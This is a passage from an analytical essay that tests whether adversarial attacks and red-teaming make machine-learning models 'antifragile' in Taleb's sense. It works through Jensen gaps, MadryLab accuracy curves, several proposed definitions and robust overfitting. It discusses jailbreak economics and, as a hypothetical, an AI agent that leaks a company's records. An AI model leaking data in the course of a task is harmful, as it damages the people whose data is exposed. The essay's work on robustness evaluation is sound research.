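The choice of range also affects which model looks best, because the curves for different models can cross. Most benchmarks test at a single ε. When Scionis and colleagues changed ε from the standard value, 17 defended models for CIFAR-10 shifted by at least five places in the ranking under one measure of perturbation size. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, all ten models shifted by at least two places under another measure.

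Researchers should therefore fix the range before they see the results, and base it on what real attackers can do. Images have a natural outer limit. Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable, and that a change of 0.5 can turn any picture solid grey. For text, the limit has to come from the number of attempts or the budget an attacker is likely to have.

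Detecting a small gap also requires a large test set. If accuracies are near 50% and each of three attack strengths is tested on a separate sample of 1,000 images, the gap has a standard error of about two percentage points.

### An attacker is not volatility

Jensen's inequality is about averages over a probability distribution. For example, Taleb and Douady judge the fragility of a house against the distribution of earthquakes. Unlike earthquakes, attackers look for a model's weakest point.

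*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) calculates how much larger a change in a random direction must be than the smallest adversarial change to switch a model's answer. If an input consists of $d$ numbers and the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to it, the random change must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large, or about 388 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. But if an attacker can choose freely within a random 1% of the available directions, a change ten times the smallest adversarial change is enough.

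Random testing can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who knows how the system works may find one directly.

The inequality can still apply to models under attack, provided that it averages over the right thing. Let $f(s)$ be the model's average payoff when an attacker of strength $s$ makes the most damaging change available for each input:

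$$f(s) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\delta \in S_s} u(x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $S_s$ is the set of changes allowed at strength $s$, and $u$ is the payoff on one input. The attacker chooses the change that gives the minimum inside the brackets. If attackers' strengths vary for reasons unrelated to the model, such as their budgets, Jensen's inequality applies to $f$. If $f$ is convex, the model does better against a mixture of weak and strong attackers than against attackers who are all of average strength.

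That advantage disappears if one attacker controls the mixture. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, 2023) studies attackers who may change some inputs more than others, instead of facing the same limit on every input. The attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) collects several altered versions of each input, then distributes probability among them to maximize the expected loss within an overall budget.

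The invented accuracies above show what such freedom is worth. Suppose the attacker's average strength must be 2:

- Attacking every image at strength 2 leaves an accuracy of 80%.
- Attacking a random half of the images at strength 4 leaves 65%.
- Attacking a random third at strength 6 leaves 63%.
- Choosing the images that break most easily, and spending only what each one needs, leaves at most 37%.

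Now suppose the attack strength must average 6. Attacking every image at strength 6 leaves 10% accuracy, whereas attacking a random half at 4 and the rest at 8 leaves 22.5%. The uneven attack would help the model, so the attacker avoids it. An attacker who controls the spread will vary the strength where the accuracy curve is concave and keep the variation small where it is convex.

According to Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, training for the average case gives accurate but brittle models, while training for the worst case can be too conservative. As a compromise, they train a model to resist most permitted changes instead of all of them. Such a model might do very well under random stress and still fail against an attacker who finds a change it doesn't resist.

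### Improvement and convexity are separate

A payoff can rise or fall as exposure grows, and in either case its curve can bend upward or downward. These invented payoffs, at exposures of 0, 1 and 2, show all four combinations:

| Direction | Convex (gap +3) | Concave (gap −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 70, 72, 80 | 70, 78, 80 |
| Falling | 80, 72, 70 | 80, 78, 70 |

Taleb's chapter on stones and pebbles doesn't distinguish between the two rows, because it treats growing benefits from more intense shocks as equivalent to shrinking harm. They are equivalent in that both curves are convex. But exposure to attacks adds ten points in one case and removes ten in the other, so the two cases are opposites for someone deciding whether to expose a model.

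A falling convex curve may just mean that something is nearly destroyed. Taleb and West observe that harm levels off once a thing is totally broken. The classifier at strength 8 is close to that state.

A rising concave curve, on the other hand, shows improvement with diminishing returns, which can be well worth having. Suppose clean accuracy is 90% with no attacks in training, 92% with a small dose and 93% with twice that dose. The gap around the small dose is −0.5 points, so the curve fails Taleb's test for convexity, but both doses improved the model.

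Taleb makes a similar distinction in the book. He describes getting vaccinated, or taking small amounts of poison to become immune to larger amounts, as "not quite antifragility" but robustness. Adversarial training resembles vaccination. If all it does is make later attacks less harmful, the model is only robust by Taleb's standard.

### The comparison

Attacks improved a model if it is better than an identical model that had the same data and computing but no attacks. Comparing the model before and after red-teaming can't show this, because developers usually make other changes in the meantime, such as adding data, training for longer or fixing unrelated faults.

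Giving both models the same data and the same computing is hard. If they see each image equally often, training the attacked model takes far more computing, because it includes the search for attacks. If they use the same computing and the search takes seven steps, the ordinary model can train for roughly eight times as many batches, or be larger. A careful study would therefore include both comparisons. Red-teaming a language model supplies new examples as well as attacks, so the comparison model should get an equal number of new examples that nobody designed as attacks. Otherwise the benefit of extra data will look like a benefit of being attacked.

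*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* counts the computation used to search for attacks as well as the computation used to train on them. Its target was an attack success rate of at most 10%, with accuracy on unattacked inputs within two points of its starting value. Reaching that target took about 0.3% as much computation as the original training for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. This is evidence that a model can become robust with little extra computation, but it doesn't establish a gain, because the target allows accuracy on unattacked inputs to fall slightly.

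The attacks on the two models also need to be equally strong. If a developer reuses the prompts that worked on the old model, the new model has an unfair advantage, since its training included them. Carlini and colleagues advise designing attacks for the particular defence and never testing only with the attack used in training. They suggest doubling the number of search steps to see whether the attack does better, which would mean the original search was too short. They also recommend attacking a similar model without the defence. If that model seems to resist as well, the attack is probably not working.

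How much robustness is worth depends on how often attacks happen. Take the network of Mądry and colleagues, with its clean accuracy of 87.3% and robust accuracy of 45.8%, and suppose that an identical network trained without attacks would have scored 95% and 0%. If a share $q$ of inputs is under attack, the two networks are equally accurate overall when

$$95(1-q) = 87.3(1-q) + 45.8q$$

which gives $q \approx 14\%$. If attacks are rarer than that, the training lowered overall accuracy. If they are more common, it raised it, in the way that insurance pays off for people whose houses burn down. Even then, both networks do best when nobody attacks.

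### Who gains

A model's weights don't change when someone jailbreaks it. If the developer adds a filter, the deployed system improves, and if the developer trains a better successor, the series of models improves. Anyone who claims that "the model" gained from attacks should therefore specify whether they mean the weights, the deployed system or the series.

Taleb's point about evolution, that a whole can gain while its parts fail, also applies to industries. The essay reprinted in Farnam Street's *Five Rules to help you Learn to Love Volatility* gives restaurants and airlines as examples. Bad restaurants close, which makes the next meal out better. Investigators study each plane crash and remove its cause, so flying becomes safer. Taleb makes the same point about the *Titanic*, whose sinking may have prevented a worse disaster on an even larger ship. On this view, a series of language models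 could be antifragile even if every model in it were fragile.

However, the failures have to stay small and separate. In Taylor Pearson's notes on *Antifragile*, a plane crash makes the next crash less likely, while a bank failure makes the next failure more likely. AI models resemble both. Developers can investigate a jailbreak, as they would a crash, and train the model against it. But millions of people may be using copies of the same weights, so a jailbreak that works on one copy can work on all of them until the developer responds. Carlini and colleagues note that adversarial examples often work on other models, even ones with different designs and training data. Whether a series of models gains overall depends on how much damage attackers do before developers repair the model, and on how much the repair protects against other attacks.

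Attackers may gain more reliably than models, because their work fits Taleb's description of useful trial and error. A failed jailbreak typically takes an attacker a few minutes or a little computing, while a successful one can be reused and sold. Attackers can also learn from defences, as when GPT-Red became a better attacker by practising against models that were learning to resist it. If both sides improve, the stronger model may be no safer in use than the old one.

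Someone else may also bear the losses. On his website, Taleb warns of people who become antifragile by keeping the gains from volatility and leaving others with the harm, and he sets a rule against it. A developer could release a poorly tested model, learn from attacks on its customers and sell them an improved version. The developer's series of models would have gained from the attacks, but customers whose data leaked would have been harmed. Red-teaming before release, in a simulated environment, avoids most of this harm, so the two ways of learning are worth assessing separately even if they produce equally good models.

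### What a claim of antifragility must show

Carlini and colleagues warn that some useless defences would pass every item on their own list of evaluation errors, and no list can replace thought about the particular case. Still, anyone who claims that attacks made a model antifragile should be able to show all of the following:

1. **Exposure and range.** The researchers named what they varied, held other things constant, and fixed the range in advance.
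2. **Payoff.** It measures something users care about, and the results include performance on unattacked inputs.
3. **Attacks.** The researchers adapted them to each model, searched long enough, and included held-out attacks.
4. **Comparison.** An identical model had equal data and computing but no attacks.
5. **Improvement.** The exposed model beats the comparison model on the stated payoff. If it only loses less when attacked, it is more robust.
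6. **Convexity.** The Jensen gap is positive by more than the measurement error, at several step sizes, and doesn't come merely from a payoff nearing its floor.
7. **Bounded losses.** The payoff stays above a tolerable level, chosen beforehand, over the whole range.
8. **Unit and cost.** The claim identifies what gained (the weights, the system or the series of models) and counts the harm to everyone else.

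## Definitions of antifragility proposed for machine learning

*Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath, 2018) gives an early, informal definition. It calls a system antifragile if it grows "measurably better in the presence of hazards", without specifying what to measure or how much better is enough. The paper describes software designed for a wheeled robot that plans its own actions and may run into an oil spill. The software looks for new capabilities that such a hazard might reveal.

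In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) applied Taleb's stricter definition of antifragility, a convex response over some range, and knew of no AI model that met it. They were mostly engineers from the aircraft, railway and car industries, studying what it would take to certify machine learning for uses where failure can kill people. They thought it "debatable or incomplete" to claim that the randomness in ordinary training already makes deep learning antifragile.

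Researchers have since written their own definitions, most of which drop at least one of Taleb's two conditions (a convex payoff and bounded losses). Under some of these definitions, a system can qualify as antifragile even if stress only makes it worse.

### Deleting parts of a network

Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, put networks under stress by deleting some of their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They take one layer, or a whole network, and set every parameter below a threshold to zero. Then they raise the threshold in 25 steps until nothing is left. At each step they compare the accuracy with a baseline that falls in proportion to the number of deleted parameters, so with 30% of them gone the baseline is 70% of the original accuracy. The score adds up the differences:

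$$r = \sum_i \left[a_i - (1 - s_i)\right]\Delta$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of parameters deleted at step $i$, $a_i$ is the remaining accuracy as a fraction of the intact network's accuracy on the same images, and $\Delta$ is the step size, 0.04. Parameters with a positive score count as antifragile, those with a score near zero as robust, and those with a negative score as fragile.

Pravin and colleagues scored four image classifier designs on three image datasets, once with clean images and once with images altered by the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, at a strength that halved accuracy. The first and last layers were fragile in every case. Antifragile layers were clearly visible in three of the designs (two ResNets and ShuffleNet).

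Parameters can count as "antifragile" even when deleting them lowers the network's accuracy. If half of a layer is deleted and the network keeps 80% of its accuracy, that step raises the score, because 80% is more than the expected 50%. Deletion occasionally raised accuracy, but the score doesn't distinguish those cases from the ones where accuracy fell less than expected.

I would read a high score mostly as a sign of spare capacity.

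Pravin and colleagues could delete every parameter in some layers and lose only a little accuracy. They attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's output using averages stored during training, so that later layers still receive a usable signal.

The score can even reward the opposite of the convexity Taleb requires. If accuracy falls to zero once every parameter is deleted, the baseline, plotted against the share of parameters deleted, is a straight line joining the two ends of the accuracy curve. A convex curve can't rise above that line, so a positive score means that the accuracy curve bends downward somewhere.

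Another score subtracts the result on clean images from the result on attacked ones, and it can also be positive when accuracy falls on both. Suppose a network scores 90% on clean images and 45% under attack, and deleting some parameters lowers these to 63% and 36%. The network has kept 70% of its clean accuracy and 80% of its accuracy under attack, so the difference is +0.1. The paper also interprets this score inconsistently. In one place, it defines parameters as antifragile if deleting them favours accuracy on attacked images over accuracy on clean ones, and in another it gives the opposite definition.

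The scores did prove useful for training. Pravin and colleagues froze the layers they had scored as fragile and trained only the rest. The resulting networks were more accurate under attack than normally trained ones, especially on the two harder image datasets. The networks trained only on clean images, so this gain in robustness came from using attacks to choose which layers to freeze.

### Regret that grows slowly

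Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, starts from online learning, in which an algorithm makes a series of decisions while conditions change. Its regret is the extra cost it has run up compared with a sequence of reference decisions, such as the best one at each moment:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\ell_t(a_t) - \ell_t(u_t)\right]$$

At time $t$ the algorithm chooses $a_t$, the reference decision is $u_t$, and $\ell_t$ gives the loss from each. Let $V_T$ be the total variability of the environment, measured for instance by how far the reference decision moves over the whole period. Jin calls the algorithm antifragile if its regret is $R_T = h(V_T)$, where $h$ is nonnegative and strictly concave, and $h(V_T) < V_T$. Each additional unit of variability then adds less regret than the one before.

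Regret is a loss, so a concave regret curve is a convex payoff curve, and this definition preserves Taleb's first condition. For example, if regret is the square root of variability, it is 10 when variability is 100 and 20 when variability is 400, for an average of 15. At the midpoint of 250, regret is 15.8. Uneven variability therefore produces 0.8 less regret on average than even variability with the same mean, which is a positive Jensen gap in payoff.

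Regret still rises with variability, but at a slowing rate. If a concave regret curve ever turned downward, it would keep falling at least as steeply and eventually drop below zero, which the definition forbids. So over an unlimited range of variability, an algorithm that meets the definition can never have less regret in a more volatile environment.

Even concave regret may be unachievable. Jin discusses a known result that, for some sequences of events, no algorithm can keep regret below a multiple of $\sqrt{T(1+V_T)}$. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, $V_T$ grows in proportion to time, so this minimum regret also grows linearly rather than concavely. Jin replies that such proofs assume an unusually unpredictable world, whereas real environments often have patterns that an algorithm could exploit. But Jin also warns that assuming too much predictability would rule out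 the surprises an antifragile system is supposed to handle.

### Regret that falls over time

Jin and Lee's definition uses time in place of variability. They start from the difference between the world and what developers assume about it. An AI system may behave almost perfectly under those assumptions and still fail badly because they leave out a rare event or a new kind of attack.

One proposed definition of antifragility has a fast loop and a slow loop. In the fast loop, developers improve the system against the threats they know about. For a chatbot, this could mean training it to refuse every known type of jailbreak. In the slow loop, someone discovers a threat the developers missed, and the developers revise their picture of what can happen. The fast loop then starts again with the new picture.

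For each round $t$ of the slow loop, $\Delta(t)$ is the average shortfall between the system's performance and the best possible performance in a chosen comparison environment. The regret after $T$ rounds is the average of these shortfalls:

$$\mathcal{R}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta(t)$$

The system is antifragile if this average falls as $T$ grows and fragile if it rises. Jin and Lee consider a robust system, which would fall between the two, unlikely because they think unaddressed threats accumulate and move a system toward either fragility or antifragility.

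This definition departs from Taleb's because his mathematics describes how the distribution of a payoff responds to volatility, and doesn't directly cover a process in which attackers invent new methods and developers keep updating their models. It requires only that regret shrink, since regret may never reach zero when the world can change without warning.

Repeated attack and repair has to be measured over time, but the formula omits both the stressor and the curvature. Ordinary training also reduces the shortfall, so a model could qualify as antifragile without ever being attacked.

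Regret can also fall when a model is only recovering from an attack. Suppose a model scores 95 out of 100 until a new attack cuts its score to 60. Over the next three rounds, it recovers to 80, 90 and 95. Counting from the attack, the shortfalls are 40, 20, 10 and 5, and their running average falls from 40 to 30, 23.3 and 18.8. The model meets the definition, yet it has only returned to where it started. Its recovery is also concave, since each round adds less than the one before.

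Regret can fall even when the model's performance doesn't change. If stronger attackers lower the best achievable performance from 100 to 70 and the model stays at 60, regret drops from 40 to 10. Jin and Lee allow the comparison environment to change over time, so anyone using their measure should report the system's actual performance alongside it.

Their discussion of existing methods sets a higher standard than the formula. They regard adversarial training as only partly antifragile because developers usually patch known weaknesses between versions. They think red-teaming falls short because it depends largely on people, which limits its speed and scale. In their view, a fully antifragile system would adapt continuously, generalise from each failure to related ones, and reduce the rate at which new vulnerabilities appear. The formula requires none of this, so a human red team that met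 once a year would qualify as antifragile if the average shortfall fell.

### Improvement from one disruption to the next

*RESMETRIC* (2025), a tool for analysing how systems cope with disruptions, grades how much a system improves over time. It measures resilience after each disruption and checks whether the values rise or fall. A score of 0 means that resilience fell every time, and a score between 0 and 1 reflects the balance of rises and falls. If resilience never fell, the score is 1 plus the average rate of improvement. Two systems can be compared by their scores, but the scores measure improvement in the response to disruption, so a system could score highly by losing less each time.

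Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to a drone that must avoid moving obstacles while an attacker tampers with its sensor data. The drone has several policies, or rules for choosing actions. Most were trained against an adversary that partly controlled the drone's actions, with a different degree of control for each policy. A switching program tries the policies and increasingly selects the one whose estimates of future reward the attack distorts least.

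Panda and Guo call a system antifragile if its expected reward improves over time in response to stronger or unfamiliar attacks, and they offer a proof that their system is antifragile. The proof assumes that the reward under attack differs from the reward without attack by at most a fixed multiple of the distortion. Choosing a less distorted policy therefore raises the lower bound on the reward. They conclude that the reward itself must rise, which doesn't follow, because the reward can fall while its lower bound rises.

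The improvement also can't last indefinitely, because the program chooses from a fixed set of policies and can't improve further against an attack once it has settled on the best one. Under the theorem, however, the reward is still rising at a positive rate as time goes to infinity. In simulations, the drone flew shorter routes with fewer conflicts than drones using existing robust methods. This is good evidence for switching between policies, but the simulations compare defences under attack and don't show that the drone benefited from being attacked.

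### The spread of outcomes and the spread of stress

Two other proposals are closer to Taleb because they use the shape of a distribution. *Antifragile perimeter control* (2024) studies a learning system that manages road traffic while disruptions grow from one episode to the next. It uses skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. When lower values are better, as with time spent in traffic, positive skewness means a long tail of very bad results. The skewness was 0.54 for the system designed to be antifragile and close to or above 1.0 for the three alternatives. Its tail of bad results was shorter but still there, so the system was less fragile than the others.

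The same experiments show that total failure can improve skewness, a measure of shape for which lower values are better here. In a version with added uncertainty, an ordinary learning system's skewness had reached 0.96 but ended at 0.75, almost as good as the antifragile design's 0.73. Much of this improvement came from gridlock, because once traffic has stopped, further disruption can't make it much worse.

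de la Chica and colleagues measure the spread of the stress instead of the outcomes. They had a judging program score each answer on four qualities, including coherence and the handling of contradictions. They fitted a formula that predicts those scores from the amount of stress built into the prompt, then ran it backwards to estimate how much stress would best explain each answer. For the designed stress and for these estimates, they calculated

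$$\mathcal{V} = \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)] - \phi(\mathbb{E}[X])$$

and subtracted the first result from the second. Here $X$ is the stress and $\phi$ is the squared length of its vector, which makes $\mathcal{V}$ the total variance.

| Design | Loss of judged quality | Gap in stress |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 31.8% | +0.079 |
| Specialists with a coordinator | 32.8% | +0.087 |
| Debate | 33.7% | +0.078 |
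| Debate with an adaptive controller | 32.6% | +0.081 |
| Ensemble of independent analysts | 35.4% | +0.098 |

The ensemble had the largest gap and also lost the most quality. The calculation uses Jensen's inequality, but the researchers chose its convex function, $\phi$, whereas Taleb's test concerns the curvature of the system's own payoff. Random variation in the scores could also widen the estimated stress and produce a positive gap, and the fitted formula explained on average less than half of that variation.

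De la Chica and colleagues deliberately chose a weaker criterion because they think it is usually too strong to claim that current language-model systems improve under harder inputs. Their own results support this view, so they call their systems "antifragility-compatible" rather than antifragile. Nobody has yet shown that a larger gap predicts more learning. They also think the gap might shrink after successful learning, because the system would absorb stress more smoothly, or stay positive while quality improved, so the gap alone can't show whether learning worked.

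### Bounded losses and a fair comparison

The definitions differ most in what they count as a gain, and none of them fully meets Taleb's two conditions:

| Proposal | What counts in its favour | Convex payoff | Bounded losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravin and colleagues | Accuracy falls less than in proportion to deletions | Not required, and often the reverse | Not required |
| Jin | Regret grows ever more slowly with variability | Yes, but the payoff falls | No |
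| Jin and Lee | Average regret falls over time | Not required | Not required |
| *RESMETRIC* | Resilience rises between disruptions | Not required | Not required |
| Panda and Guo | Reward under attack rises over time | Not required | Only if the distortion stays limited |
| *Antifragile perimeter control* | Bad outcomes have a shorter tail | Only less concave | No, because gridlock remains possible |
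| de la Chica and colleagues | Estimated stress varies more than designed stress | Not tested on quality | Not required |

Without a limit on losses, a definition of antifragility can include a worse system and exclude a better one. Suppose an AI agent leaks a company's records in its first year, for a shortfall of 1,000, and has a shortfall of 10 in every later year. Its average regret falls from 1,000 to 505 to 340, so it is antifragile by Jin and Lee's formula. An agent with a shortfall of 10 every year would not qualify, although it never does worse than the first agent and avoids the leak. Jin and Lee recommend testing in simulations, where failures are recoverable, but their definition doesn't require this.

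None of the definitions requires comparing the stressed system with an identical one that was never stressed. Pravin and colleagues' retraining experiment comes closest, because it compares networks trained with and without information from attacks. They report improved accuracy under attack, which leaves open whether a network can also get better at its ordinary task.

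## Testing a trained model against stronger attacks

A trained model can't gain from a stronger attack, but as attacks get stronger, its payoff can fall along either a concave or a convex curve. Adversarial training might turn a concave curve convex, or it might only flatten it. For a linear classifier, a case simple enough to work out by hand, it can only flatten the curve.

### The linear case

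A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class by the sign of the total. Let the margin $m$ be that total on a clean input, counted as positive when the classifier is right. An attacker who may change every number by up to $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by pushing each one against its weight. This lowers the margin by $\varepsilon w$, where $w$ is the norm of the weights, here the sum of their absolute values. The payoff under attack, measured as negative loss, is then

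$$u(\varepsilon) = -\log\left(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon w)}\right)$$

If $p$ is the probability that the attacked classifier gives to the correct answer, the first two derivatives are

$$u'(\varepsilon) = -w(1-p), \qquad u''(\varepsilon) = -w^2\,p(1-p)$$

The second derivative is never positive, because $w^2$, $p$ and $1-p$ are never negative. The curve for each input is therefore concave, and so is the average of these curves over many inputs. Training can change $m$ and $w$, but no choice of weights makes the curve bend upward.

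Here are two invented models, the second standing for the adversarially trained one:

| Attack strength ε | Ordinary model ($m=4$, $w=4$) | Adversarially trained model ($m=2$, $w=1$) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −0.018 | −0.127 |
| 0.5 | −0.127 | −0.201 |
| 1 | −0.693 | −0.313 |
| **Jensen gap** | **−0.229** | **−0.019** |

The gap shrinks by a factor of about 12 but stays negative. Most of the change comes from $w^2$, which falls by a factor of 16. The second model also makes less confident predictions, which makes $p(1-p)$ somewhat larger and cancels part of the improvement. The second model's loss on clean inputs is seven times the first model's.

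Which model is better depends on how much the attacks vary. If every attack has strength 0.5, the ordinary model has the smaller loss, 0.127 against 0.201. If half the inputs face no attack and the other half face strength 1, the average strength is the same, but the ordinary model's average loss rises to 0.356 and the trained model's only to 0.220. So the trained model is much more robust, but variation still raises its loss a little.

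### What does not carry over to deep networks

In a deep network the margin need not fall in a straight line, because the direction that does the most damage changes as the input moves. If $m(\varepsilon)$ is the lowest margin an attacker of strength $\varepsilon$ can reach, the same calculation gives

$$u'' = (1-p)\left[m'' - p\,(m')^2\right]$$

The payoff is convex wherever $m''$ is greater than $p(m')^2$, which is possible in principle if the margin drops steeply and then levels off. This happens most easily when the model has already failed, because a slight levelling-off is enough once $p$ is close to zero.

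The linear result is about loss, but most published tests report accuracy. Even for a linear classifier, the curve of accuracy against attack strength can bend upward, because accuracy depends on how many inputs have margins near the breaking point.

### Measured curves

MadryLab's *robustness* software library includes test results for networks of the same design trained against attacks of several strengths. The CIFAR-10 results below are percentages of images classified correctly. The attack is a 100-step gradient search, and its strength is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

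| Attack strength | No attacks in training | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1.0 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 95.3 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 |
| 0.25 | 7.3 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 62.1 | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 40.2 | 52.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 18.1 |

These accuracies give the following Jensen gaps, in percentage points:

| Strengths compared | No attacks in training | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1.0 |
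|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5 | +40.4 | −3.7 | −1.8 | −0.4 |
| 0, 0.5, 1.0 | +47.5 | −5.4 | −4.6 | −1.5 |
| 0, 1.0, 2.0 | +47.6 | +26.0 | +7.7 | −2.8 |

The undefended network has by far the largest positive gaps, because a change of length 0.25 already makes it misclassify nearly all images. Judging by the gap alone would make it look like the most antifragile of the four.

Up to strength 1, the trained networks all have negative gaps, which move closer to zero as the dose goes up. This resembles the linear case, where the sign stayed the same and the curve got flatter. Over the widest range, a larger dose moves the gap from +47.6 to −2.8. Adversarial training therefore turned a convex curve into a concave one, the opposite of what a reader of Taleb might hope for. The training still helped, because accuracy at strength 1 rose from 0% to 52.6%.

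Stronger attacks could change the sign of the smaller gaps. MadryLab also trained a CIFAR-10 network against attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, the limit that Mądry and colleagues used. Its accuracies at strengths 0, 8 and 16 are 87.0%, 53.3% and 17.6%, which gives a gap of −1.0. But *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the same network at 49.25% for strength 8 because it uses a stronger combination of attacks. If a stronger attack lowers the accuracies at strengths 8 and 16 by equal amounts, the gap rises by half that amount. A drop of four points at both strengths, about the difference *RobustBench* found at strength 8, would change the gap from −1.0 to about +1.0. A correction of that size could also reverse the gaps of −1.8, −1.5 and −0.4 in the table, but not the larger ones.

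On ImageNet, the accuracy of one of MadryLab's trained networks falls in an almost perfectly straight line as attacks get stronger. The network was trained against changes of length 3, and its accuracy is 57.9% with no attack and 50.7%, 43.0% and 35.1% at strengths 1, 2 and 3. The gaps around strengths 1 and 2 are −0.2 and −0.1. When the limit applies to each pixel instead, the gaps are positive. For a network trained at strength 8, the gap is +0.7 over strengths 0, 4 and 8, and +6.8 over strengths 0, 8 and 16, with accuracy down to 4.8% at 16. For a network trained at strength 4, the same two gaps are +4.2 and +19.2. Training against stronger attacks again brought the curve closer to a straight line, but this time the curves were convex.

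Each row of the CIFAR-10 accuracies also shows the response to attack dose. Against attacks of strength 0.5, training doses of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 give accuracies of 0.1%, 70.1% and 68.6%. Accuracy rises sharply over the first half of the dose and falls slightly over the second, giving a gap of −35.7. Against attacks of strength 2, the same doses give 0%, 5.0% and 18.1%. Here accuracy rises faster over the second half, giving a gap of +4.1.

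A rising, convex payoff fits Taleb's definition of antifragility, but it is weak evidence here because accuracy starts at zero and cannot go lower. The network trained at attack strength 1.0 still gets more than four in five images wrong at that strength, and it is less accurate than the undefended network on clean images.

### Beyond the trained strength

Accuracy falls fairly gradually as attacks strengthen, up to the strength used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks were at least as accurate against weaker attacks as against attacks of that strength, as expected.

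Past that point, accuracy often falls faster. MadryLab's network trained at length 0.5 loses 21 points of accuracy between strengths 0 and 0.5, and another 30 between 0.5 and 1. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports a sharper drop on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. A network trained at 0.3 gets 98% of clean digits right and 91% at strength 0.3, but only 15% at 0.4. (The paper's text gives this last figure as 30%, which would still be a steep drop.) If accuracy had fallen in a straight line from 98% to 15%, it would have been about 36% at strength 0.3. The actual figure is 55 points higher, so the curve is strongly concave.

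This closely resembles Taleb's coffee cup. A test that stopped at 0.3 would have missed the break. Taleb and Douady advise banks to test a larger shock than the one they have prepared for. That advice applies equally to a network whose developers themselves chose the attack strength used in training.

At still higher attack strengths, the curve flattens because little accuracy is left. The same paper reports accuracies of 87%, 53%, 18% and 1% at strengths of 0, 8, 16 and 32 for a CIFAR-10 network trained at strength 8. The gap is −0.5 over strengths 0, 8 and 16, and +26 over 0, 16 and 32. At strength 32, the network does worse than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time with ten classes.

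### When longer training on attacks makes a model worse

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that too much adversarial training can make a network less robust to attacks on new images, whereas longer ordinary training usually doesn't harm performance on new images. Rice and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network at strength 8 and tested it throughout the run. Its robust accuracy peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the size of the weight updates, and then fell to 48.6% by the end, even though the network kept getting better at resisting attacks on its training images. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

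The same pattern appeared on four image datasets and for two ways of measuring attack strength. The drop was largest on ImageNet, where robust accuracy at attack strength 4 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%, although the final figure varied a lot over the last few passes through the data. Neither changing the schedule of weight updates nor changing the size of the network prevented the drop.

Of the remedies Rice and colleagues tried, stopping training early worked best. Developers can set some images aside, attack them during training and keep the version of the network that resists best. When Rice and colleagues did this with a network trained by the plain method of Mądry and colleagues, its robust accuracy matched that of TRADES, a newer method that many researchers regarded as a substantial advance. TRADES had also relied on early stopping, and when they let it run to the end, its robust accuracy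 fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They chose the best versions by their results on the test images, which slightly inflates the best scores but can't explain drops of this size.

Robust overfitting makes it hard to argue that more exposure to attacks always strengthens a model. After the network's robustness peaked, each further pass through the data exposed it to new attacks, and it became easier to attack. But every pass used the same photographs, so the decline may have come from a lack of new images rather than too many attacks.

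### Why resisting attacks takes more data

Two years earlier, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had studied how many training images a network needs in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Under attack, their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified almost every training image but only 47% of new images. It correctly classified about 87% of new images when they were not attacked.

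They explained this with a simple mathematical model. An input consists of $d$ numbers, each the sum of a weak signal about the class, typically of size 1, and random noise of size up to about $d^{1/4}$. Because there are so many signals, a linear classifier that uses the numbers from a single labelled example as its weights can classify clean inputs with at most 1% error.

The trouble is that those weights are mostly noise. Ignoring constant factors, the margin $m$ on a typical input is about $d$, but the sum of absolute weights $w$ is about $d \times d^{1/4}$. An attacker can cancel the margin with a change of only $d^{-1/4}$ to each number, which is tiny when $d$ is large. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, and $w$ falls with it. To keep $\varepsilon w$ below $m$, the learner needs roughly

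$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

examples. At a fixed attack strength, an input with four times as many numbers therefore takes about twice as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better on data of this kind, however clever it is. Better methods can reduce the requirement by at most a factor of about $\log d$.

Real photographs aren't made this way, and the need for extra data depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose numbers take only two values, roughly imitating the nearly black-and-white digits in MNIST. A classifier that first rounds every number to the nearer value can resist attacks on these inputs without the extra examples, because rounding erases small changes. A defence like this would fail suddenly once the changes were large enough to push numbers past the cut-off, which may partly explain the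 MNIST collapse at 0.4.

The additional examples don't all need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into two parts. The first is ordinary error, which takes labels to measure. The second is how often an attack changes the model's answer, which can be measured without labels. They showed in theory and in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that training on unlabelled images can reduce the second part.

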